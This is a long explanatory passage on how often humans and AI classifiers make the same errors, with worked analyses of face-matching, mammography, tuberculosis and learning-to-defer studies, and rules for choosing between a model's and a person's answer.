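The mixed pair is the best choice only if its combined ability exceeds that of both other pairs. The theory applies to any number of possible answers, including two. If the correlations are 0.4 for the mixed pair and 0.7 for the others, and the human is right 89.6% of the time, as in the invented set, the mixed pair is best when the model's accuracy is between about 84% and 95%. If the mixed pair's scores were uncorrelated, the range would be about 70% to 99.9%. The model in the invented set has an accuracy of 92.2%, which is inside both ranges. The narrower range is only an illustration, because it is not known whether the correlations from noisy images hold for scans or loan applications.

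This bound assumes the best possible method of combining the judges' confidence. Their yes-or-no answers alone are not enough, because when two judges disagree, each side has one vote.

### Evidence from image recognition

Most of the measurements come from tasks with ten or more possible answers. In the 2020 experiments, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some images were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the combined images, kappa was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. Kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network that was supposed to work more like a brain. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not reliably make errors more like people's.

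Networks have improved since then. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 of them on images with six new, very artificial kinds of distortion. Nineteen people made 11,400 judgements of such images in a laboratory, again with 16 categories. The best network outperformed the best person, averaging 67.5% against 55.2%. Kappas between people and networks ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart caption, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text.

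Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks use different strategies from people. The low kappas are consistent with that, but two features of the test make them hard to interpret. First, differences in accuracy limit kappa, so a network with an accuracy of 67.5% could not have a kappa above 0.60 with the average person, who scored 47.0%. Second, the mix of distortion levels can raise kappa. The images ranged from barely distorted to almost unrecognisable, and everyone does worse on heavily distorted images, so judges can share errors beyond chance on the full set even if they share few beyond chance at any one level of distortion.

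*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* looks at difficulty instead of a single kappa. It compares three sets of human labels, each about 82% accurate, with 13 machine classifiers on small photographs in ten categories. When the researchers sorted the photographs by machine confidence, machine accuracy rose steeply with confidence (a slope of 1.00), but human accuracy hardly rose (0.11). Sorting by how many machines classified a photograph correctly gave similar slopes, 1.00 and 0.08. People outperformed the machines on photographs with low machine confidence. But both people and machines did worse on photographs that took people longer to label or that people disagreed about more.

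This evidence suggests that cases people find hard will probably be hard for machines too, but that machines may also have difficulty with cases people find easy. Machine confidence would then be useful for finding likely model-only errors. However, the machines learned from error-prone human labels. People mislabel hard photographs most often, so the machines may have done worse on those photographs because the labels they learned from were less accurate.

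Kappa is calculated the same way in a yes-or-no task, since it uses only right and wrong, but its typical values differ. Suppose that the model and the human both find the same 20% of cases too hard, guess at random on those, and get everything else right. With 16 possible answers, both guesses are nearly always wrong and kappa is 0.92. With two, each guess is right half the time and kappa is 0.44, although the same cases are hard for both. A kappa of 0.4 is therefore stronger evidence of common difficulties in a yes-or-no task than in a 16-way one.

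It also helps to know the kappa between two people on the same cases. If people agree with one another no better than chance, as the annotators did on the face pairs that the models got wrong, a low kappa between a person and a model doesn't show that the model is unusual.

### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models often publish accuracy for people and models separately, but a few recent ones give joint counts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions of the kind people face when supervising AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a factual claim is right. Some of the questions have more than two possible answers. The human answer was the most common one among three paid raters, who worked without AI help. The model was Anthropic's Sonnet.

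*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives the same breakdown for 89 management research pitches. The human answer was the majority vote of 48 experts, and the model was a pair of language models trained for the task. The expected figures and kappas below follow from the published counts.

| | Safety questions | Research pitches |
|---|---:|---:|
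| Both right | 49.8% | 27.0% |
| Model-only errors | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| Human-only errors | 15.5% | 36.0% |
| Shared errors | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Shared errors are about equally common in both studies, but they are clearly more common than expected by chance only on the safety questions. The experts were wrong about most of the pitches, so they would have shared many errors with almost any judge. With only 89 pitches, the estimated kappa of 0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.16 to 0.22.

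When Sonnet was wrong on a safety question, the raters were right 37% of the time. Model-only errors were relatively common in questions about whether an AI system was being deceptive, and human-only errors in questions about bias. These rates should not be taken as typical of ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that both people and models find difficult, and excluded any on which a screening model scored 70% or more.

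In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used a true yes-or-no task. They asked 136 members of the public and four language models that accept images whether each picture was AI-generated. The 200 real photographs and 1,200 generated ones were of the kind people submit as legal evidence, such as a picture of a cracked screen or a dented car. The models never called a real photograph generated, so every false positive was human-only.

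The misses were very different. The models detected an average of 5.9% of images from one of the best generators, while people detected 48.5%. From these rates alone, a model missed and a person caught between 43% and 48.5% of the images on average, which is an unusually narrow range. Tan and colleagues describe human and model errors as largely uncorrelated. For these images that was nearly inevitable, because with error rates so far apart kappa can't exceed about 0.12.

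They found that the four models' errors were strongly correlated with each other, and other studies found the same. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between the right-or-wrong records of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, but 0.41 between people and models. Someone who always knew which of two judges to trust would be right on 74.9% of the test questions if the judges were the two models, and on 78.1% to 79.1% if they were a person and a model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measures overlap differently, by dividing the errors that two models share by all the errors that either makes. The average was 0.52 on one set of political texts, compared with about 0.13 if the errors were unrelated. For the model and the human in the invented set, the same measure is 0.23, compared with 0.05 if the errors were unrelated. A second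 language model is therefore likely to miss many of the first one's mistakes, and a person with similar accuracy is often a better check.

Prompting a model to make different mistakes from people may not work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines forecasts, where an error is a distance from the truth rather than a wrong "yes" or "no", and finds that people and language models tend to err in the same direction. The researchers prompted the model to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human reasoning, or to rely on different information. Very few of these prompts made the combined human and model forecasts better than the human ones.

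## A worked study of face matching

Border officers and software both make yes-or-no decisions every day about whether two photographs show the same person. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested two face recognition models on 5,460 pairs of photographs and tested people on a selection of the same pairs. Readers can use the published counts to rebuild part of the eight-cell table and check the study's conclusions against it.

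### The design

The photographs come from DemogPairs, a set of 10,800 images of 600 people, with equal numbers of men and women and of people labelled Asian, Black and white. The two models, IR50 and LightCNN, each turn a photograph into a list of numbers and answer "same person" if the lists for two photographs are close enough. A false positive therefore means matching two different people, and a false negative means failing to match two photographs of the same person. The researchers rescaled the models' scores so that 0.5 means both answers are equally likely.

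To save money, the study collected human ratings for only 543 pairs. These were all 363 pairs counted as machine errors and 180 that the machine got right, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. Each of the 180 counted 28 times, to represent the correct answers that nobody had checked. The annotators were 162 members of the public, who earned £0.70 for every ten pairs. The human answer for each pair was the average of three annotators' ratings.

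### Which machine made the 363 errors

The published versions of the study define a machine error differently. In the workshop version, Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues average the two models' scores and count an error when the joint answer is wrong. In the longer version, they count an error when at least one of the models is wrong. The longer version also lists each model's errors, and these show that the 363 fit the second definition:

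| Machine errors | False negatives | False positives | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IR50 wrong | 160 | 71 | 231 | 95.8% |
| LightCNN wrong | 181 | 88 | 269 | 95.1% |
| Both wrong | 104 | 33 | 137 | 97.5% |
| At least one wrong | 237 | 126 | 363 | 93.4% |

When the two models agree, their average gives the same answer, so the averaged answer makes at least the 137 errors they share. It would make all 363 only if the wrong model were the more confident one every time the two disagreed, which is very unlikely. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which the averaged answer's accuracy was above 95%, which means fewer than 273 errors.

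The main results count a "machine" error whenever either model fails, so the "machine" is less accurate than either model alone. An organisation that used the averaged answer would probably see fewer model-only errors than the study counts. One that used IR50 alone would see at most 71 model-only false positives, rather than 120.

### What people got right

People wrongly accepted 6 of the machine's 126 false matches (4.8%), which leaves 120 model-only false positives. They also rejected all 90 sampled pairs that the machine had correctly rejected, so that sample contains no human-only false positives. With 90 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 4%.

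The same-person pairs are harder to sort because the paper doesn't report how many of the human errors were among the machine's 237 misses. People got about 30% of the 327 pairs wrong, or roughly 98. If they had been equally likely to fail on every pair, about 71 of their errors would have been among the machine's misses. The paper reports that human errors were concentrated on the pairs the machine also missed, so the number should lie between 71 and 98.

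| Truth | Machine | Pairs judged | People wrong | People right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| different people | wrong | 126 | 6 | 120 |
| different people | right | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| same person | wrong | 237 | 71 to 98 | 139 to 166 |
| same person | right | 90 | 0 to 27 | 63 to 90 |

People also made between 30% and 41% of the machine's misses, compared with 4.8% of its false matches. These rates support the researchers' claim that false matches are mostly errors people would not make. But the machine made almost twice as many misses as false matches, so more of its model-only errors were misses (at least 139) than false matches (120). An engineer who checked only the false matches would therefore overlook more than half of the model-only errors.

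The published figures also don't show whether people or the machine made fewer errors overall. Each same-person pair that people got wrong in the sample of 90 represents 28 human-only misses. If the sample contained no such pairs, people were right on about 98% of all 5,460 pairs; if it contained 27, they were right on about 85%. With ten, people would have made more errors than the strict machine. The annotators' level of agreement suggests that such errors were not rare. On the 180 pairs that the machine got right, their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) was 0.51, so two annotators gave the same answer only about three quarters of the time.

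Part of people's success at rejecting false matches may come from caution rather than skill. Somebody who answered "different people" every time would catch all 126 false matches but would also reject every same-person pair. The annotators did far better than that, but they still rejected almost a third of the same-person pairs. Of the 69 pairs that Estévez Almenzar later identified as leaving people least certain, 63 showed the same person. *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (2020) found a slight bias towards "different" in three of its four matching tests, and Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers leaned the same way. A comparison at only one human cut-off can't separate this caution from skill.

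### Pairs that defeat both models

People did worse on pairs that both models got wrong than on pairs that only one got wrong. For same-person pairs, they made more errors. For false matches, they still mostly gave the right answer but chose "Probably not" more often than "No". Even that difference was not significant between the false matches made by both models and those made by LightCNN alone (p = 0.17). The researchers don't report the number of human errors in each group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

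The two models were both wrong on 137 of the 5,460 pairs, compared with about 11 expected if models with their error rates erred independently. Their error consistency is 0.53. One possible reason for the shared errors is that both models were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs in which roughly three quarters of the people are white. Some pairs are also probably hard for anyone, since people struggled with the same ones. Two models with different training data might share fewer errors, which would make disagreement between them a better warning of mistakes.

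Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, however, report a Fleiss' kappa of −0.29 between the models on the machine's errors and interpret it as great disagreement. The figure is a product of how they selected the pairs. Keeping only pairs on which at least one model is wrong throws away every pair on which they agree because both are right. On the remaining 363, the models gave the same answer 137 times, or 37.7%. They answered "same person" 292 times out of 726, so chance predicts 51.9% agreement, and

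κ = (0.377 − 0.519)/(1 − 0.519) = −0.29.

Any two good models would look quarrelsome after this selection. On all 5,460 pairs, the kappa for their answers was 0.92.

The longer version gives the annotators' figure of −0.05 twice, once for pairs the machine got wrong and once for pairs the annotators got wrong. The selection distorts the second figure in the same way, because it removes the pairs that all three annotators got right. It doesn't distort the first, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the table. People usually answered "different" to the false matches and "same" to most of the misses, so they should have agreed with each other more than chance predicts. The −0.05 is therefore weak evidence that people have no common view of the machine's errors.

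### The review queue

The researchers used their results to decide which of the machine's answers people should check first. They prioritized pairs with a score near 0.5 and pairs on which the models disagreed. In a simulation, checking 10% of the pairs in this order corrected 148 errors and raised accuracy from 93.5% by 2.7 percentage points, which they round to 3. Checking the same number without the reordering corrected 27 errors, roughly in line with the 36 or so of the 363 errors that a random tenth of the pairs would contain.

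The method works because the models' scores are usually close to 0 or 1, while many of their errors have scores in the middle. With it, people corrected 98 of 126 false matches (78%) but only 50 of 237 misses (21%).

The size of the gain is less convincing. An accuracy of 93.5% implies about 355 errors, so the simulation seems to have started from the strict machine. IR50, the better model, is right on 95.8% of the pairs without human help, and the reviewed system is right on about 96.2%, so most of the gain disappears when the comparison is with IR50 alone. Prioritising disagreements is also bound to look good here, because the strict machine is wrong by definition whenever the models disagree. A system that averaged the scores would have got some of those 226 pairs right, leaving fewer errors for people to correct.

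The human workload may also be larger than it sounds. The researchers describe the 10% as 546 annotations, but if three people still judge each pair, that is 1,638 judgements. They also don't say whether the 148 corrections are net of correct machine answers that people overturned. This matters because the overseer's answer replaces the machine's, and people have trouble with same-person pairs. The simulation had human answers for only 180 of the roughly 5,100 pairs the machine got right, so one human mistake among these 180 could represent 28 new errors.

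Accuracy also treats a false match and a miss as equally bad. In January 2020, a false match led to the arrest of Robert Williams, the first documented wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States. The 148 corrections would remove 41% of the machine's errors. They would remove 69% of the harm from those errors if a false match did ten times as much harm as a miss, but only 24% if a miss did ten times as much harm as a false match. All three figures assume that reviewers introduce no new errors. An organisation that was especially worried about false matches would also raise the threshold, so its remaining false matches would differ from those in this study.

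### Newer algorithms and other reviewers

The study ran IR50, from 2019, and LightCNN, from 2018, at a loose setting. If half of the pairs showed different people, as the sampling suggests, IR50 wrongly matched about 2.6% of the different-person pairs. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* used commercial algorithms with a false match rate of at most 0.1%. From the loosest to the strictest setting, individual reviewers became worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, so a change in caution alone does not explain why the share of false matches they accepted rose from 8.5% to 21%.

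These rates aren't directly comparable with 4.8%, which is the error rate when three people's answers are averaged. If three people err independently and the majority decides, a panel error rate of 4.8% corresponds to about 13% for each person. One reviewer might then accept 17 of the 126 false matches, instead of the panel's 6. The same calculation turns the newer study's 8.5% and 21% into about 2% and 11% for a panel of three. Real reviewers tend to err on the same pairs, so a panel would help less than these figures suggest. The newer study also used only the three highest-scoring false matches in each range for each algorithm, so its estimates are pessimistic and depend on very few faces.

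In both studies, people caught most false matches, even without training. The 4.8% figure is not a safe estimate for a current system at a strict setting, where a lone reviewer may miss one false match in five.

Trained examiners would probably do better. In *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues used a test of 84 pairs of faces and modelled pairings among 27 forensic examiners, 32 students, 14 other people and a neural network. They point out that combining two judges' decisions can raise or lower accuracy, depending on who is paired. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) also uses an 84-pair test, in which half the pairs show the same person, taken by people ranging from untrained students to professional examiners. Data like these could show how many of a machine's errors remain model-only when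 it is compared with more skilled people.

In practice, reviewers may also see the machine's answer, which the annotators did not see. In the follow-up experiment, Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues had people judge 30 pairs and let them revise each answer after seeing a machine's suggestion. On the harder of two sets of pairs, suggestions that were right 95% of the time raised average accuracy from 58% to 65%, and suggestions that were wrong 95% of the time lowered it from 54% to 38%. On the easier set, the mostly right suggestions raised accuracy from 71% to 80%, and the mostly wrong ones lowered it only from 64% to 61%. Each figure comes from 20 people, and the researchers made the mostly wrong suggestions by reversing the machine's scores, so the mistakes in them were not the ones a real model tends to make.

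People given good advice still scored well below the 95% they would have reached by always accepting it. Carragher and Hancock (2022) found the same in five experiments with a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. The system helped people, but they consistently did worse than the system alone. If reviewers had to check every pair, they could therefore introduce more errors than they corrected. That is a reason to send them only the doubtful pairs, and to have them answer before they see the machine's decision.

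## Deciding when to follow the model

When a model and a person judge the same case separately and disagree, the final decision can use only one of their answers. In the invented set they agree on 886 of the 1,000 cases, so a rule for choosing affects only the other 114. *Deferring* to the model means using its answer in a case where they disagree.

### The direction of the disagreement

| Model | Human | Cases | Truly "yes" | Truly "no" | Model right |
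|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| yes | no | 54 | 22 | 32 | 41% |
| no | yes | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80% |

Deferring to the model only when it predicts "no" and the human answers "yes" leaves 68 errors, against 78 for always deferring to it and 104 for the human alone. The model is right in 70 of the 114 disagreements (61%), but its accuracy depends on its answer. It is right four times out of five when it alone predicts "no", and wrong more often than right when it alone predicts "yes". The 68 errors are the 34 that the two share, 22 positives that only the model found and 12 that only the human found.

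Under this rule the final answer is "yes" only if both judges answer "yes". People need to review only the 218 cases that the model flags, because the answer to the other 782 will be "no" regardless. The organisation makes fewer errors than either judge would alone, and people review less than a quarter of the cases.

Any rule that chooses between the model's answer and the human's keeps the 34 errors they share. A perfect rule would make no other errors, while one that chose wrongly at every disagreement would make 34 + 114 = 148. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would leave 91 errors on average, more than using the model alone. Making fewer than 34 errors requires information beyond the two answers, such as a biopsy or a third judge's opinion.

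The two percentages in the table come from small groups. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's lone "no" runs from 68% to 88%, so deferring to it is well supported. The interval for the lone "yes" runs from 29% to 54%, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, following the human in those cases may not be the better choice. Choosing the best of several rules on the data used to derive them also slightly overstates how well that rule performs, so the organisation should check its choice on new cases.

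### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Debevoise & Plimpton give the example of a dermatologist and a machine that are equally accurate at judging moles but make different mistakes. Removing a harmless mole is a minor nuisance and missing a melanoma can be fatal, so they suggest a biopsy if either judge suspects cancer. They accept that this increases the total number of errors. Suppose that a miss in the invented set costs as much as ten false alarms:

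| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow the human | 40 | 64 | 104 | 464 |
| Follow the model | 30 | 48 | 78 | 348 |
| "Yes" only if both say so | 52 | 16 | 68 | 536 |
| "Yes" if either says so | 18 | 96 | 114 | 276 |

The rule with the fewest errors is now the most expensive, and the rule with the most errors is the cheapest.

To find the best rule for any costs, take one direction of disagreement at a time. Let p be the share of those cases that are truly "yes", and let a miss cost c times as much as a false alarm. Answering "yes" to all of them costs 1 − p per case on average, and answering "no" costs cp. "Yes" is therefore the cheaper answer when

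p > 1/(1 + c).

The cut-off is 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 9% when a miss is ten times as bad. When only the model answers "yes", p is 22/54, so acting is worthwhile if c is above 32/22, or about 1.5. When only the human answers "yes", p is 12/60, so c has to be above 4. Requiring both judges to answer "yes" is therefore best when c is below about 1.5, always following the model is best between 1.5 and 4, and acting on either "yes" is best above 4.

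Always following the human is never the best rule for this pair, however false positives are weighted against false negatives. It would mean acting on the human's lone "yes", which is right 20% of the time, while ignoring the model's, which is right 41% of the time. With another pair of judges, the human's lone "yes" might be right more often than the model's, and then always following the model would never be the best rule.

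Some organisations can't name a cost ratio but can set a limit, such as the 5% of legitimate applications that Alves and colleagues allowed their fraud model to flag. Such a limit implies a cost ratio, which is worth working out because a false positive in their case prevents an honest person from opening an account.

All of these calculations require paired counts. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines what a forecaster can safely do without them. The forecaster knows how their own forecasts relate to the outcomes, but has only a minimum for how closely the AI's do. If the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, the forecaster can adjust slightly for whatever is new in the AI's forecast and be sure of doing better on average. If the errors are positively correlated, as the paper found for people and language models, that guarantee holds only if the AI is good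 enough, or the forecaster bad enough, to make up for the correlation. This limit is a reason to collect the counts rather than ignore the model. The errors in the invented set are also positively correlated, but the counts still let us find a rule that beats both judges.

### Rare conditions

A rule that works at one base rate can fail at another. The odds that a disputed case is truly "yes" are

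base-rate odds × (share of positives in dispute this way / share of negatives in dispute this way).

The model says "yes" and the human "no" for 22 of the 200 positives (11%) and 32 of the 800 negatives (4%), a ratio of 2.75. The human says "yes" and the model "no" for 6% of each, a ratio of 1, so a case with these answers is no more likely to be positive than one drawn at random.

If only 2% of cases were positive and the ratios stayed the same, about 41 of every 1,000 cases would have a lone "yes" from the model, and 2.2 of those would be truly positive. The model's lone "yes" would then be right about 5% of the time instead of 41%, and the human's would be right 2% of the time. If a miss is still ten times as bad as a false alarm, neither reaches the 9% cut-off, so the best rule changes from acting on either "yes" to requiring both. A miss would have to be about 18 times as bad as a false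 alarm to justify acting on the model's lone "yes", and 49 times as bad to justify acting on the human's.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran software on the X-rays of 93,319 patients from clinics and hospitals in Yichang, China, and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients (0.3%). The software flagged 13,515 patients, including 229 of the 273. The radiologists flagged 679, including 70 of the 273, and the software also flagged all 70.

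The software and the radiologists agreed in flagging 638 patients. The software alone flagged another 12,877, of whom 159 (1.2%) had confirmed tuberculosis. Acting on a flag from the software alone would be worthwhile only if missing a case were at least 80 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of an infectious disease if the follow-up is a cheap sputum test, but it is much less likely if the follow-up is a hospital stay. Jiang and colleagues point out that some flagged patients may have had undiagnosed tuberculosis, which would make the software's record better than it looks. The radiologists alone flagged 41 patients, none of whom had a confirmed infection.

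*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreements in both directions between radiologists and software in a German programme. The software tagged some examinations as normal. If it rated an examination highly suspicious and the radiologist did not, it showed an alert and the radiologist looked again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Consensus meetings considered 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

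At least 9% of the software's lone alerts were therefore cancers, compared with 0.25% of the cases that radiologists found suspicious and the software tagged "normal". The true gap may be wider, because the 204 excludes any cancers among the alerts that radiologists rejected. But the comparison favours the software, because the figures cover only its most confident answers, since it left uncertain examinations untagged, and because some of the radiologists had seen the "normal" tag before they judged the case.

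Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, which were more than half of the total. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. However, the 20 cancers that only the radiologists suspected would have been missed.

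### Sending each case to the better judge

The direction of a disagreement is a crude guide to when to follow the model, because it treats all cases where only the model says "yes" alike. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 4.1% of the patients whom the software scored above 0.75 had confirmed tuberculosis, compared with only 0.4% of the others it flagged. A finer rule uses the details of each case to estimate how likely the model and the person are to be wrong. It can also work before anyone has looked at the case, which saves human time.

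Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, were early to treat this as a separate problem. Their task was to decide whether a patient with diabetes needed to see an eye specialist, based on photographs of the retina. They trained one small network to predict which photographs doctors would disagree on, as a stand-in for human error, and another to predict which ones the diagnostic model would get wrong. They then ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, gave the model those with its greatest predicted advantage, and divided the doctors' time among the rest.

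That difference has a simple meaning in terms of the earlier graded definition. If h is the chance that a person errs on a case and m the chance that the model does, then

h − m = h(1 − m) − m(1 − h),

which is the chance of a human-only error minus the chance of a model-only error. Shared errors drop out because routing can't prevent them.

Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the model had one of about 4%. The best division of work between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the photographs that suited them, and part from having more doctors look at each of those photographs. Doctors were more reliable than the model on only about 5% of the photographs. The improvement was much larger when Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by true error rates instead of predicted ones, so better predictions of who will err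 could reduce errors more than a slightly better diagnostic model would.

Raghu and colleagues also found that the model made no errors on the 44% of photographs ranked most suitable for it. Ranking by the model's own uncertainty, which takes no extra training, gave an error-free group of 35%. Even if a machine's error counted as much worse than a doctor's, those photographs would still go to the model. However, they set the edge of the group by looking at where the first errors appeared, and they also chose the best division of work after seeing the results. A hospital that fixed both in advance should expect slightly worse results and an occasional error in the "error-free" group.

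### Learning to defer

Researchers now study this kind of routing under the name *learning to defer*. The name can mislead, because here the model defers to the person. To avoid confusion, we can say that the system *hands over* a case. If the only aim is to make as few errors as possible, the ideal system hands over case x when

P(person is right about x) ≥ P(model's likelier answer to x is right).

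When the model is 70% sure of "no" and its confidence is accurate, the case should go to the person if they are right about at least 70% of similar cases. A simpler method, *rejection learning*, hands over the cases the model is least sure about. Alves and colleagues explain that this method ignores how well the person will do. It would send a radiologist every badly blurred scan, even though the radiologist may also be guessing.

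Training such a system is harder than stating the rule. As *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes, the algorithms can't minimise the number of errors directly, so they have to minimise a substitute. Much of the theory concerns which substitutes lead to the right answer. A more practical obstacle is that many of the methods need a human answer to every training case, and some need several. Few datasets have these answers, so Alves and colleagues built 50 artificial fraud analysts with different skills and biases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses real people's labels, but pools them into three "experts" and adds noise. Its method was more accurate than a weak baseline that trusted the classifier whenever it was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random.

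Reviewers also have limited time. Alves and colleagues limit how many cases each analyst receives in each batch, because free time at the end of the month doesn't help with a queue at the beginning. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that sends some of a language model's answers to a few busy reviewers. The system has to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but it gets human feedback only on the cases it sends to reviewers, and only after a delay. This is a version of the selective labels problem in which the system's own routing determines which outcomes are missing.

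The rule also assumes that a person's accuracy stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the person's accuracy in the rule change over time, and trained a system to hand over fewer cases when the person was likely to be tired. On photographs in ten categories, with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. For chest X-rays, they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the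 methods easier to tell apart, so that result doesn't show how much a hospital would gain.

Most of the improvement came from knowing how far into a session the person was. Withholding all information about the person's recent mistakes reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. This is useful because such information is often unavailable, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use it to monitor staff. They also warn that a system that has stopped handing cases to a person can't detect that the person has recovered. And when the system rates the person as unreliable, it takes over more of the work, which leaves fewer people watching if the model is actually the one failing.

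Routing can cause the human errors it is supposed to avoid. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that three common methods hand over to people far too many cases of whichever class is rare in the training data. On a set of chest X-rays, systems that handed over about a tenth of all cases handed over 38% to 48% of the rare class. People then see a very different mix from the one they expect. In an experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. They got 72% of the smooth ones right when the mix was even, 62% when nine in ten were smooth, and 79% when only one in ten was. The same happened with the other class.

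Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people who have given the same answer many times in a row start to doubt it and switch. The participants were amateurs who got no feedback and no warning about the mix of cases, so trained staff who know what kind of case they receive may do better. The finding still affects the simplest rule in this section. If people reviewed only the 218 cases the model flagged in the invented set, 78% of the cases they saw would be truly positive, instead of 20%. The predicted total of 68 errors depends on their making the same mistakes as when they judged all 1,000 cases, and they might not.

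### Testing whether the person adds anything

Before paying people to check a model, an organisation may want to know whether their judgement adds information to the model's answers. One test uses the groups that Alur and colleagues look for, whose members no available model can tell apart. If people's answers still correlate with the truth within such a group, they add information. In the invented set, the human adds information both among the 218 cases that the model flagged and among the 782 that it cleared. Among the cases the model flagged, 90% of those the human also flagged are truly positive, compared with 41% of those the human cleared. Among the cases the model cleared, the corresponding figures are 20% and 2.5%.

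That doesn't mean we should follow the human in both. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, a case that is 20% likely to be positive should still get a "no", even though the human's "yes" makes a positive eight times as likely.

The same distinction matters for Alur and colleagues' main example. They compared how well eight algorithms and three radiologists detected a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. In a group of 148 patients, all eight algorithms answered "yes" for everyone. The first radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group without a collapsed lung and detected 84.0% of the collapsed lungs. All three radiologists outperformed every algorithm by the study's measure of accuracy, which is based on how strongly answers correlate with the truth. An algorithm that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on that measure, however often it is right.

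The published percentages fit a group of 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The algorithms therefore made 42 errors, all of them false alarms, while the three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. The radiologists' answers contained information that the algorithms' answers lacked, but using them instead would have avoided at most one error and introduced 7 to 29 missed cases in place of false alarms. A better use of the radiologists' judgement would be to request another look at the patients they cleared.

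### Correcting errors without a person

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates try to correct a classifier's answers with two additional programs. The first uses the probabilities that the classifier gave to each class to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, the second predicts whether the error is "non-human" under their superclass rule. If it predicts a non-human error, the pipeline changes the answer to the most likely class in the other superclass, such as a benign condition instead of a malignant one. It leaves other suspected errors unchanged because the classifier's second guess might be worse.

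These corrections reduced "non-human" errors by 34.1% on photographs of skin lesions (from 220 to 145), by 12.6% on images of prostate tissue (from 191 to 167) and by 7.7% on the cats and dogs. On the prostate images, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52. On the skin lesions, however, false alarms fell from 153 to 75 while missed malignancies rose from 67 to 70. If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, as the main experiments of the companion paper assume, the harm on skin lesions fell by 16% rather than 34%. If a miss is more than 26 times as harmful, the pipeline increased the harm.

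A simpler method may also achieve much of the gain on skin lesions. On 1,512 images, a classifier trained only to separate benign from malignant made about 160 errors (89.4% accuracy), compared with about 145 for the pipeline (90.4%) and about 220 for the original classifier (85.5%).

The superclass rule selects errors by severity and no doctor judged the images, so the results don't show how many model-only errors the pipeline removed. If the corrected lesions were borderline cases that also confuse dermatologists, the pipeline mostly removed shared errors. Where a person already checks every answer, correcting shared errors would help more than correcting errors the person was going to catch, because no rule for settling disagreements can remove an error that the person and the model both make.

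### Should the human prevail?

Debevoise & Plimpton object to the assumption that when a person and a machine disagree, the machine is wrong. They find it implied in laws on automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which says that people should not be subject to "solely automated" decisions that significantly affect them. In the invented set, assuming that the human is right gives 104 errors, compared with 68 under another rule, and it is not the best rule at any cost ratio. Anyone who defends the assumption on grounds of accuracy needs paired counts that support it.

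But requiring a person's involvement doesn't mean presuming that the person is right. A hospital can let its doctors overrule the model and still tell them that, when they diagnose cancer and it doesn't, the model is right 80% of the time. (The next section discusses what they do with that information.) Other arrangements automatically favour neither the person nor the model. Debevoise & Plimpton suggest letting the machine prevail when the person may be impaired, as when a truck pulls over because its driver has fallen asleep. For mammograms they favour a second look at clear disagreements, which is how the alerts in the German programme work.

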